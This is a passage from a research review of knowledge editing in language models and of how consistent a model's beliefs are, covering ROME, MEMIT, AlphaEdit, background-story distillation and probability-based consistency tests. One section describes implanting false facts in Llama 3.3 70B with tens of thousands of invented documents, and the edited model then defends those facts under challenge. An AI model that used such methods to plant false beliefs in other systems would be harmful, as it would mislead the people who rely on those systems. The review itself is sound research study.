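| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Setting weights to zero cannot add a fact to a network, such as who discovered radium. If a mask trained on other facts restores that answer, the information must still be in the network, and the edit must have been keeping it from reaching the output. The way the edits operate makes it less surprising that the same positions work for so many facts. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's signal about 35 times stronger than normal, and attention in later layers carried forward more of the new answer and less of the old one. The later feed-forward layers behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask removed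 the excess attention. When the researchers kept the mask in place, ROME's success rate on new edits fell from 98 to 38 percent, so most edits seem to need these weights.

The old fact can therefore remain in the network after the edit, much as it remained despite the false statements in Paraselli and colleagues' prompts. An edited network may contain two incompatible entries, one of which normally determines the output.

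The evidence is limited because the three models are small and none is recent, the internal analysis covers only two of them, and the unseen facts involve the same ten relations as the training facts. The mask also failed to reverse between 18 and 32 percent of unseen edits. Holmov and colleagues argue that suppression explains why edits fail to spread to related facts, since the network's other information still fits the old fact. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the edits that are easiest to reverse also spread least.

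### What should follow from a changed fact

Propagation is the spread of a changed fact to the answers that depend on it. Suppose the firm has moved its head office to York, and an engineer edits the assistant's weights to reflect the move.

| Question | Answer before the edit | Answer if the edit propagates |
|---|---|---|
| In which city is the firm based? | Leeds | York |
| Which river runs through that city? | The Aire | The Ouse |
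| Is the head office still in Leeds? | Yes | No |
| Where was the head office ten years ago? | Leeds | Leeds |
| Who founded the firm? | The founder's name | The same name |
| Does the finance director live near York? | Probably not | More likely than before |

The first question only rewords the edited fact. The second combines it with a fact already stored in the network, the third depends on understanding that a firm has one head office, and the next two test whether the edit changes anything it shouldn't. Early editing tests concentrated on rewordings and unrelated facts. From 2023, benchmarks of "ripple effects" and multi-step questions added questions like the second. The best known, MQuAKE, includes questions such as who is married to a new head of government. Models edited with the methods of the time usually answered the direct question correctly but failed the one that depended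 on it. TRACK later applied a similar test to facts supplied in the prompt.

People wrote the multi-step questions for such benchmarks by hand or from templates, which limits the subjects they cover. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, try to produce the consequences automatically. Their software collects facts related to an edit from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and searches them for regularities. A language model then turns each regularity into questions. One rule is

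spouse(X, Y) and citizenship(X, Z) ⇒ nationality(Y, Z)

so changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian should change the answer to a question about her husband's nationality.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 large on the new facts, with a limit on how far the weights could move, produced the largest gap between scores on the edited facts and on their consequences. On a 0-to-100 scale of word overlap with the expected answer, the model scored 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.5 on the consequences. On the same questions, ROME scored 10.2 on the edited facts and 6.1 on the consequences. Knowledge Neurons, an older method, scored higher on the consequences (14.3) than on the edited facts (1.3) when applied to GPT-2 XL.

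These results are weak evidence about propagation. The low scores mean that most edits barely took effect, so there was little to propagate. A model that answers questions about the consequences of an edit it hasn't learned is probably relying on what it knew before. The benchmark's rules are also a problem. Married people often share a nationality, but a woman who becomes Australian does not make her husband Australian. A model that left his nationality unchanged would be reasoning well, but the benchmark would mark it wrong.

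### When the right consequences are undefined

The difficulty with Hobson's husband is an example of a general problem. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that researchers often can't say how an edited model ought to answer. Editing is a form of belief revision, and philosophers don't agree on how a rational person should revise beliefs.

Editing one fact often leaves unclear which other beliefs should change. If someone tells a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the statement doesn't indicate which. Simple corrections raise the same problem. Saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't give the new address. Edits that contradict basic knowledge are worse, because nobody can list what would follow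 if the moon were made of cheese. It isn't even clear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and mistaken it for rock.

An edit also comes without a source or context. A person told that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so and whether somebody moved it, but an editing method receives only an input, "The Space Needle is in", and an output, "London". A rational believer's conclusions would depend on the answers to such questions and on their other beliefs, so two models with different background knowledge could respond differently to the same edit and both be right.

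If Andreas is right that a network represents the beliefs of many authors, it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. An edit that shows up in one style of text but not in another may have changed only one author's belief. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit could then fail to generalise because of the editing method, because the model cannot stay consistent, or because it has learned to imitate inconsistent writers. They also doubt that ordinary training teaches a network to revise beliefs. The network learns to predict a fixed body of text, so there is no reason to expect a few more steps of the same training to make it revise its beliefs rationally.

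To get a case where the right answer is known, they built an artificial world. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from an adjusted version of the database Wikidata, in which some properties make others more likely. Where someone studied, for instance, affects their probable occupation. The researchers trained a transformer with 83 million weights on these sentences and fitted a statistical model to the same data to serve as the ideal reasoner. If s is a person, the ideal reasoner calculates the probability of an occupation as

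P(occupation | s) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school | s)

where the sum runs over all schools. In an invented case, an edit raises the probability that someone attended a certain university to 0.95. If 60 percent of its graduates are politicians, compared with 10 percent at the only other school in question, the probability that this person is a politician should become 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575.

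The edited network learned the new facts almost perfectly. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a second question about the same person, the network's accuracy on that question fell from 97 percent before the edit to 1 percent after it. The network also didn't reliably accept a sentence stating that the edited fact was true. The edits clearly failed to propagate in a setting where the objection doesn't apply, but the network was tiny and had never properly learned what words like "not" and "true" mean. Hase and colleagues expect that a larger network might do better.

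In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad go further, arguing that direct editing can't systematically fix factual errors. They prefer designs that keep facts in a searchable store outside the network, although such designs can still leave copies of the facts in the weights, as Co-LMLM did.

### Teaching the story or the cause

Adding detail to the bare edit can answer part of the objection. If the engineer's edit included an account of the move, with the date, the closure of the Leeds office and the warehouse that stayed behind, most questions about the firm would have definite answers. Two methods from 2026 train models on such accounts.

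In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a short story around each new fact. The model being edited then writes questions that require combining the new fact with something it has already learned. If the new fact is that Robert Sterling runs McDonald's, one question is about the slogan of the company that Robert Sterling runs. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers with the story in its context. A second copy, the student, usually isn't given the story, and training adjusts its weights until its answers resemble the teacher's.

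The researchers tested this on Qwen3-32B with counterfactual edits from MQuAKE. In the table, "direct questions" ask for the edited fact itself, and "dependent questions" require reasoning from one or more edited facts.

| Method | Direct questions, immediate answer | Direct questions, after written reasoning | Dependent questions, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0% | 24.7% | 7.4% |
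| MEMIT | 93.2% | 28.9% | 11.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 35.5% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions | 100% | 99.3% | 27.1% |
| Teacher and student, direct questions only | Not tested | 99.4% | 60.8% |
| Teacher and student, dependent questions | Not tested | 97.9% | 83.0% |

(The last two rows refer to versions that also train the student on the teacher's written reasoning.)

AlphaEdit's score fell from 97.6 to 35.5 percent when the only change was an instruction to reason before answering. This result bears most directly on whether the model's beliefs are unified. Written reasoning usually helps a model combine facts, but here it gave the model more opportunities to revert to the old fact. This happened even with a version of the new method trained only on final answers. In one case, the model recalled the edited claim that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, described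 it as fictional in its reasoning, and went back to the original fact.

A network trained on dependent questions might store each consequence as another separate association, as Balesni and colleagues suspected of models trained on whole documents. Some results count against this. The score stayed at 82.8 percent when the researchers put the dependent questions into forms that the training hadn't used. In a separate set of realistic edits, the student trained on final answers correctly answered 99 percent of questions that required combining two or three new facts, when it could reason in writing. It had presumably learned to use the new facts, at least for questions of this general type.

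Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, focus on the cause of a change. After an AlphaEdit edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, Llama 3.1 8B first said the tower was in Rome, then denied it and said Paris. The researchers call this self-refutation and measured it with direct questions and with a harder prompt that offered both cities and asked the model to describe the tower before choosing.

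Li and colleagues also approximated a perfect edit by writing the new fact at the start of an unedited model's answer and letting the model continue. Qwen2.5 7B then contradicted the sentence in 95.6 percent of cases. When the prompt included an explanation, such as a diplomatic agreement under which workers took the tower apart and rebuilt it in Rome, the figure fell to 6.6 percent. The first result doesn't quite prove, as Li and colleagues claim, that inserting isolated facts inevitably causes conflict, because an unedited model can be expected to correct a false sentence that someone else has put into its answer. The second result is more informative because the model had the same knowledge of Paris in both conditions. The explanation was enough to make the two facts compatible, since a tower can have been in Paris once and be in Rome now.

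Their editing method, CODE, trains this explanation into the weights, again using a teacher that is given the explanation and a student that isn't. The table shows results for two-step questions, then the rate of self-refutation.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 14.0% correct, 29.4% self-refuting | 31.3%, 30.8% |
| WISE | 35.0%, 19.3% | 7.8%, 74.5% |
| CODE without the explanation | 14.8%, 22.7% | 62.0%, 54.4% |
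| CODE | 67.0%, 6.5% | 75.3%, 5.8% |

The third row shows the results without the cause. Qwen could still answer most of the two-step questions, but it contradicted itself more than half the time. A model can therefore reason from a new fact and also reject it, so a high score on questions that depend on the new fact doesn't establish that the old one has lost its influence. Llama needed the cause both to answer the two-step questions and to avoid contradicting itself. When asked why the change had happened, the edited models gave the cause they had learned in 66 to 87 percent of the successful counterfactual cases. WISE did better than AlphaEdit on one model and far worse on the other, which suggests that how well its routing works depends on the network it is attached to. All of these results come from models with at most 8 billion weights.

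### Belief depth

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of implanted facts, with a larger model and more varied questions. It defines belief depth as how far an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training, and divides it into generality, robustness and internal representation. Slocum and colleagues implanted each of 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to physical impossibilities, separately in Llama 3.3 70B.

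For every fact, Slocum and colleagues first wrote a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true, with background, supporting arguments and likely implications. They say that this helps with facts whose consequences are underspecified. If gravity followed a different law, for example, the length of the year might change or some mechanism might preserve it, and the description can settle which. This partly answers Hase and colleagues, because it is easier to work out what follows from the description than from the fact alone, but a few paragraphs still leave most of physics undecided.

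The researchers compared three ways of implanting the fact:

- Prompting put it in the model's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 versions designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used whichever worked best.
- For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and edited each one.
- Synthetic document finetuning trained the model on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the description, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each invented document, the model tended to bring up the fact in answer to unrelated questions.

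To test generality, they gave the models tasks where the fact was relevant but not mentioned. For the false fact that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model might have to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and left out ambiguous responses. Prompting and document training both got the models to use the false facts in these tasks, but worked less well for the most absurd ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest, as one would expect from a method that writes separate entries.

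Success on these tasks is weaker evidence of propagation than it looks, because the universe context includes implications of the edited fact. If some of the 40,000 documents discuss bakery safety at 450°F, the model could answer a question about bakery safety correctly without inferring anything from the baking temperature. The estimates are stronger evidence because they involve several steps and the training documents are less likely to contain the exact figure.

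When challenged, prompted models often gave up the false fact, but models trained on documents usually kept it. The researchers told the models that they had learned something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", asked them to find the error in a text that assumed the fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against it for four turns. In these debates, the document-trained models often tried to convince Claude, citing details from the invented world. Their persistence is hard to reconcile with the idea that they merely accepted the fact, in Stalnaker's sense, without believing it. Longer reasoning also made almost no difference. When the researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens, it rarely changed its position while reasoning.

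Probes trained on the model's internal representations to distinguish true statements from false ones mostly classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false, after either prompting or document training. Prompted facts passed this test even though the model abandoned them when challenged, so a probe of this kind cannot show by itself how deeply a model holds a belief.

The researchers also ran a stricter test, designed to favor detection of the implanted facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, combined these with 20 facts they hadn't implanted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 to classify the one left out. The table shows the results for false facts implanted through document training.

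| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, in all five cases |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | No, in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
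| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Yes |

The first row is the least impressive because implanting these events is closer to filling a gap than to replacing a belief. The training data contained nothing to contradict them, and the unedited model often treated them as plausible anyway. Even when a probe detects an implanted fact, this doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up a trace of this wording instead of a judgement about truth. Still, the probe results are consistent with the models' behaviour, since the facts that the probes detected most easily include the ones that models gave up most readily when challenged.

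### Gravity in a problem and in a text

The gravity case shows how a belief can be shallow. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance between them, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the force. Under an inverse-cube law, it would leave an eighth. After document training, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. Its beliefs about the law of gravity even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it could identify the law as false.

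An access table for this model needs at least two rows. The information available to it is that gravity falls with the cube of the distance when it is solving a problem, but that gravity doesn't fall this way when it is criticising a text. This looks like Lewis's case of the street and the railway, except that the experimenters know where one of the two beliefs came from.

Asking the model to criticise seems to expose a false fact only when the model also has strong contrary information, as it does for gravity, which its original training text must have described correctly thousands of times. The request could be responsible by itself, since a model that has to find an error will look for one, but the same request usually failed to expose the more plausible false facts.

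Instead of fragmented beliefs, the model might have a single, middling degree of confidence in the inverse-cube law. If it were 60 percent sure of the law and 99 percent sure of every other sentence in the text, it would use the law in problems and still choose it as the most likely error. This would explain a model that only called the law doubtful, but not one that calls it false. Calling the law false requires a confidence below 50 percent, and a model with that little confidence wouldn't use the law in problems unless it had some other reason to, such as treating its training documents as a guide to what users want.

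Holmov and colleagues' results make the fragmented reading more plausible, since they show that an old fact can remain in a network after a successful edit. But they studied ROME and MEMIT, and training on 40,000 documents changes a network much more widely. Researchers could test this more directly with a second edit, training the model to accept the inverse-square law only when it criticises texts and then giving it the physics problems again. If its solutions returned to the inverse square, both tasks would depend on the same information. If it went on using the cube, the network would be revising the law separately for each task.

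## Tests of consistency across stores and contexts

Editing a network's stored information about the law of gravity a second time would test whether two of its tasks depend on the same information. This kind of test is easier to run on a whole assistant, because a tester can switch off the search, rewrite a note and read the logs.

### Four kinds of question

The table applies four tests to the office assistant.

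| Test | Example | Result if belief is unified |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question by each route | "Where is the firm's head office?" with only the index available, then with only the notes | The same answer |
| Ask the negation | "Is the head office in York?" and "Is the head office outside York?" | "Yes" to one and "no" to the other |
| Ask for a conclusion whose premises are in different stores | The index has the York address, and a note says that trips to York need approval. "Do I need approval to visit the head office?" | "Yes" |
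| Change one store and query through another | Correct the train note to York, then ask for the address with search off and no notes loaded | "York" |

The negation test catches models that tend to agree with whatever they are asked. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) measures belief in a statement E by asking a model about both E and its negation:

w = (p(true | E) − p(true | not E)) / (p(true | E) + p(true | not E))

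For example, a hypothetical model that gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for "the head office is in York" and 0.1 for the negation scores 0.8. If it gives 0.9 and 0.8, it scores 0.06, because "true" gets a high probability for both statements.

The third test needs a control. If the assistant gets the approval question wrong, the tester should put both premises into one prompt and ask again. A second failure would point to poor reasoning, while a success would mean that the assistant can draw the conclusion but didn't bring the premises together. One right answer is weak evidence, since "yes" is easy to guess. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) therefore uses questions about several neighbouring facts and estimates the odds that a belief is structured, given that the model answers them all correctly. If a structured belief gives the right answer to each question with probability 0.9, an isolated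 one does so with probability 0.5, and the questions are independent, then each right answer multiplies the odds by 1.8, and five multiply them by about 19.

The tester should also record actions, since the assistant can name one city and book a ticket to the other. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether language models' stated beliefs match their decisions, and separately whether those beliefs follow the rules of probability. An agent can act on its stated beliefs even when they fail the second test.

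The tester should start a new conversation for each query and turn off note-saving. Otherwise the assistant may save its first answer in a note and read it back when the tester tries another route.

### Which store answered

The first test assumes that the tester knows which store an answer came from. Switching the stores on and off helps the tester find this out. In the table, "on" means that the software puts the York letterhead or the Leeds train note into the context.

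| Index | Notes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Leeds |
| On | Off | York |
| Off | On | Leeds |
| On | On | York |

The second row shows that the letterhead can change the answer. The third row is ambiguous because the weights and the note both contain Leeds, and the tester can't switch off the weights. The tester can instead temporarily replace "Leeds" in the note with a third city, such as Hull. If the answer becomes "Hull", the note supplied it. If it stays "Leeds", the answer probably came from the weights, although the model may have processed the note and overridden it.

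Removing one store at a time can also mislead when two stores contain the same fact. If the index and the notes both contained "York", the assistant could keep answering "York" after losing either one, and only removing both would show that it depended on having one of them. Testing every combination of n removable stores means testing 2ⁿ combinations, which is manageable for three stores but not for thirty.

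### The contradiction rate

To compare two stores across many facts, a tester can calculate

contradiction rate = (shared facts with incompatible answers) / (facts that both stores answer)

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions, the index and the notes both answer 150 of them, and the two answers to 30 of those cannot both be true. The contradiction rate is 30/150, or 20 percent. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would give 3 percent, but that would count questions that one or both stores left unanswered as agreement. The tester should report separately how many questions each store answers.

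Some of the 30 contradictions may be noise. A language model's output is partly random, so the assistant may give two different answers from the same letterhead. The tester therefore asks each store every question twice. If the two answers differ for 8 percent of the facts, averaged over both stores, the contradiction rate between stores exceeds the rate within a store by 20 − 8 = 12 percentage points, or about 18 facts.

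The subtraction has a simple justification. For one fact, let pₐ be the probability that the first store leads to answer a, and qₐ the probability that the second does. If different answers are always incompatible and each query is independent, the chance of a disagreement between stores is 1 − Σ pₐqₐ. The chance that a store disagrees with itself is 1 − Σ pₐ² for the first and 1 − Σ qₐ² for the second. Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between stores leaves

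excess = ½ Σ (pₐ − qₐ)²

This measure is zero only when each answer is as frequent from one store as from the other. If both stores produce "York" 90 percent of the time and "Leeds" 10 percent, their answers will differ 18 percent of the time, but two answers from the same store will differ just as often.

With only 150 facts, the excess of 12 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 19. The calculation also doesn't identify the 18 facts, so the tester would have to repeat the 30 doubtful questions many times to find the stable conflicts. Those conflicts may have only a few causes. For example, one firm's move could make its address, telephone code and nearest station all wrong.

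### Coherent stores that fit no single belief state

A contradiction rate of zero doesn't guarantee that the stores are jointly consistent. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each work in either Leeds or York, and three stores each hold information about two of them.

- The index gives a probability of 0.9 that Ann and Ben work in different cities.
- The notes give 0.9 that Ben and Cal do.
- An attached module gives 0.9 that Ann and Cal do.

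Each store can be coherent by itself. The index could assign a probability of 0.45 to Ann working in Leeds and Ben in York, 0.45 to the reverse, and 0.05 to each of the two cases in which they work in the same city. If the other two stores assign probabilities in the same pattern, each gives every person it covers a 50 percent chance of working in York. Asking where Ann works therefore yields the same probability through either route that mentions her.

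No single belief state can contain all three probabilities. With three people and only two cities, at least two people must share a city, so either 0 or 2 of the three pairs are in different cities. The expected number of such pairs is the sum of the three probabilities, which can't exceed 2 in any single probability distribution, but here it is 2.7.

Comparing the stores two at a time would miss the problem. The index and the notes are consistent if Ann and Cal have at most a 0.2 chance of working in different cities. Every other pair of stores is also consistent, and the conflict appears only when the third probability is added. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) had ChatGPT rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10, but even perfect pairwise ratings would not detect this conflict. Detecting it requires testing all three probabilities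 together. Sheaves are mathematical structures for this kind of test, which checks whether pieces of local information fit into one global picture.

The same conflict can be expressed as a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, set out the usual assumption that someone who gives an event a probability of q should be willing to pay up to q for a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. Suppose the assistant buys one contract on each pair, pricing each with the store that covers that pair. It pays 0.9 for each of the three contracts.

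| Where the three people work | Contracts that pay | Received | Paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one city | None | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Two in one city, one in the other | Two | 2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The assistant loses at least 0.7 wherever they work, though each contract's price was fair according to the store consulted. Elga and Rayo allow each row of an access table its own credence function, so the loss doesn't show that any one row is irrational, but it still falls on the person who relies on all three answers.

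### Separate conversations and shared ones

Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in the probabilities that three models gave for future events. They used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules: two wordings of the same event should receive the same probability, an event should be at least as probable as any narrower version of it, and the probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes should add up to 1.

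When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate chat, the models' answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one dialogue, this fell to 10 percent of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers infer that the models can apply the rules but have no persistent representation shared across separate conversations.

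Some of the violations may be noise, since a model that gives the same claim a probability of 0.30 in one chat and 0.31 in another already offers a bettor a small, sure profit. The improvement within one dialogue is also ambiguous, because a model that can read its earlier answers can adjust later ones to match. Asking the office assistant all the questions in one conversation would measure this ability along with any unity between its stores.

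### Answers after an irrelevant sentence

When a question reaches a system by different routes, the surrounding text usually differs as well as the source. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) measured how much irrelevant surrounding text affects models' answers. Sixteen models answered each question in six benchmarks 30 times as written and 30 times with a neutral sentence in front. For instance, a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle preceded an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Ten more models took only the statistics benchmark.

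Their measure, Cross-Contextual Consistency or C3, is

C3 = 1 − D(answers to the original question, answers after neutral sentences)

where D is a distance between the two distributions of answers, scaled from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues then asked whether high scores went with correct answers. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, averaged over the 16 models. Guessing would give 0.5.

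| Benchmark | Agreement on repetition | Agreement across paraphrases | Model's stated confidence | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
| MMLU (high-school statistics) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.847 |
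| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |

The models' own statements of confidence were almost useless. C3 was better than simple repetition on every benchmark, but only by 0.015 to 0.079. It had a larger advantage in calibration on SimpleQA's hard questions, where the average gap between score and actual accuracy was 0.166 for C3 and 0.393 for repetition.

C3 compares distributions of answers, so a model can score high without giving the same answer every time. A model that answered "Leeds" half the time and "York" half the time, both with and without the extra sentence, would score perfectly. A high score alone is therefore not enough to show that a system has one belief about the firm.

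Adding neutral sentences is still useful for comparing stores, because it gives a stricter baseline than repeating the same question. If the added sentences raised disagreement within each store from 8 to 11 percent, only 9 of the 20 points of disagreement in the invented example would remain to be explained by a difference between the stores.

### Beliefs as a conversation grows

A model's beliefs can also change as a conversation adds text. This is hard to measure with ordinary benchmarks, because a model that solves more problems also tends to give matching answers before and after the text is added. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. Its test compares the model's beliefs before and after the context grows, and separates inconsistency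 from biases and failures of reasoning.

Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did improve consistency, but models trained this way also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent belief and surface consistency need not go together.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tests consistency with a game of twenty questions, in which a model secretly chooses an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model is externally inconsistent if its answers contradict each other. It is implicitly inconsistent if its chosen object changes while its answers remain compatible. For example, if the object changes from an eagle to a hawk, "yes" to "Is it a bird?" and "no" to "Can you eat soup with it?" are correct for both, so the transcript would contain no contradiction.

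Drift is a fault in this game because the questions give the model no reason to change its choice. New evidence does give a reason, and Bayes' theorem determines how far a probability should move. Suppose a model initially gives York a probability of 0.4 and Leeds 0.6. It also says that a letterhead with a York address would turn up with probability 0.8 if the head office were in York and 0.1 if it were in Leeds. After seeing the letterhead, it should believe York with probability

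(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.84

A model that instead answers 0.6 has not updated in line with its own probabilities. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure such departures, which they call the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the paper compares a model's final probabilities with the product of its own initial probabilities and likelihoods, over four fixed hypotheses.

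Chen and colleagues tried several ways of getting models to use evidence. With some, the models made nearly Bayesian updates, while with others they seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the tasks than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer from this that the models' probabilities misrepresent the world. For example, if firms often print a branch address on their letterheads, a likelihood of 0.1 for Leeds is too low, and an exact calculation using it gives too much confidence in York.

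Model size seems to matter more for updating than it did in Tsujimura and colleagues' test. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models updated more coherently. The two results are compatible because the 2025 paper concerns how models respond to evidence, while Tsujimura and colleagues' test concerns how stable a belief remains as text accumulates.

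Written reasoning can also change a model's answer. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B a problem about invented proteins in which the correct probability of one hypothesis was 0.967. The model answered 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. The prompt contained every number the model needed, so reasoning improved its calculation. The result doesn't show that reasoning would make the model consult a note or document that its software had left out of the prompt.

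### Repair by constraint solving

After a tester finds contradictions, software can try to remove them. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) places a question-answering model called Macaw inside a system that records Macaw's answers as true or false, each weighted by the model's confidence. The system also has weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A constraint solver can reverse any recorded answer, but each reversed answer and each broken rule adds its weight to a total penalty. The solver looks for the set of answers with the smallest total, a problem known as weighted MaxSAT.

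This example applies the method to the office assistant, using invented weights. The recorded answers are "the head office is in Leeds" (0.7), "the head office is in York" (0.6) and "the current letterhead has a York address" (0.9). Under one rule, the head office can't be in both cities (1.0). Under another, if the current letterhead has a York address, the head office is in York (0.5).

| Change | Answers reversed | Rules left broken | Total penalty |
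|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reject Leeds | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Reject York | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Reject York and the letterhead | 0.6 + 0.9 | 0 | 1.5 |

The solver rejects Leeds, even though Leeds has more weight than York. Without the letterhead, it would have rejected York. In a real case from BeliefBank, the model classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have broken other rules, including one involving the model's belief that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

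BeliefBank's second mechanism adds relevant recorded answers to the prompt for each new question. For example, Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that swallows are not fish. Kassner and colleagues tested both mechanisms on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules. They defined consistency as the share of applicable rules that the answers obey. A rule applies if the system labels its condition true. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which falls when the system labels false statements true or true statements false.

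| System | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With relevant earlier answers in the context | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the constraint solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

Combining the two raised accuracy slightly, to 86.6. Much of the benefit came from correcting the model's tendency to accept false statements, such as "A poodle is a bathroom". It recognised about 98 percent of the true statements, but only about 54 percent of the statements it accepted were true. Rules that exclude one category when another applies are well suited to removing such errors, so the gain might be smaller for a model with more varied errors.

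Kassner and colleagues had to supply the rules. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, had a second model estimate them. Their system, ConCoRD, collects several possible answers to each question, and the second model judges whether pairs of answers support or contradict each other. In simplified form, the score of a set of answers is

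score = Π p/(1 − p) × Π (1 − r)

The first product is over the chosen answers, each with probability p, and the second is over the relations those answers violate, each with estimated probability r.

Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a model whose most likely answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. Suppose it gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.9 for Georgia, and for Afghanistan gives Tbilisi 0.6 and Kabul 0.4. ConCoRD scores a pair of answers by multiplying their odds, and if the second model is 90 percent sure that one city can't be both capitals, it also multiplies the score for choosing Tbilisi twice by 0.1. That pair scores 9 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.35, while Tbilisi for Georgia and Kabul for Afghanistan scores 9 × 0.67 ≈ 6, so ConCoRD changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

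On BeliefBank's facts, ConCoRD raised the accuracy of the smaller of two Macaw models from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. When ConCoRD used the original hand-collected rules instead of the estimated ones, the answers were more consistent (0.934) but less accurate (0.862).

*LogicTrack* (2026) applies similar checks to written reasoning. It audits a model's steps with formal logic solvers and has a language model judge whether an assumption conflicts with the context. The instructions include an example in which the context says that a dog is round and a cat is green. They label the assumption "we don't know if cat is round" inconsistent because the context doesn't support it. By the distinction used for stores, this is a gap, not a contradiction, so using these instructions to calculate a contradiction rate would overstate it.

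None of these repairs changes the original model. BeliefBank adds another store, and its corrections affect only the answers that pass through it. Someone who queried Macaw directly would still get the answer that a pine is a vertebrate. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for scientific research keep an explicit belief state across conversations. That belief state would have the same limitation unless every part of the system used it.

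### Why consistency does not establish truth

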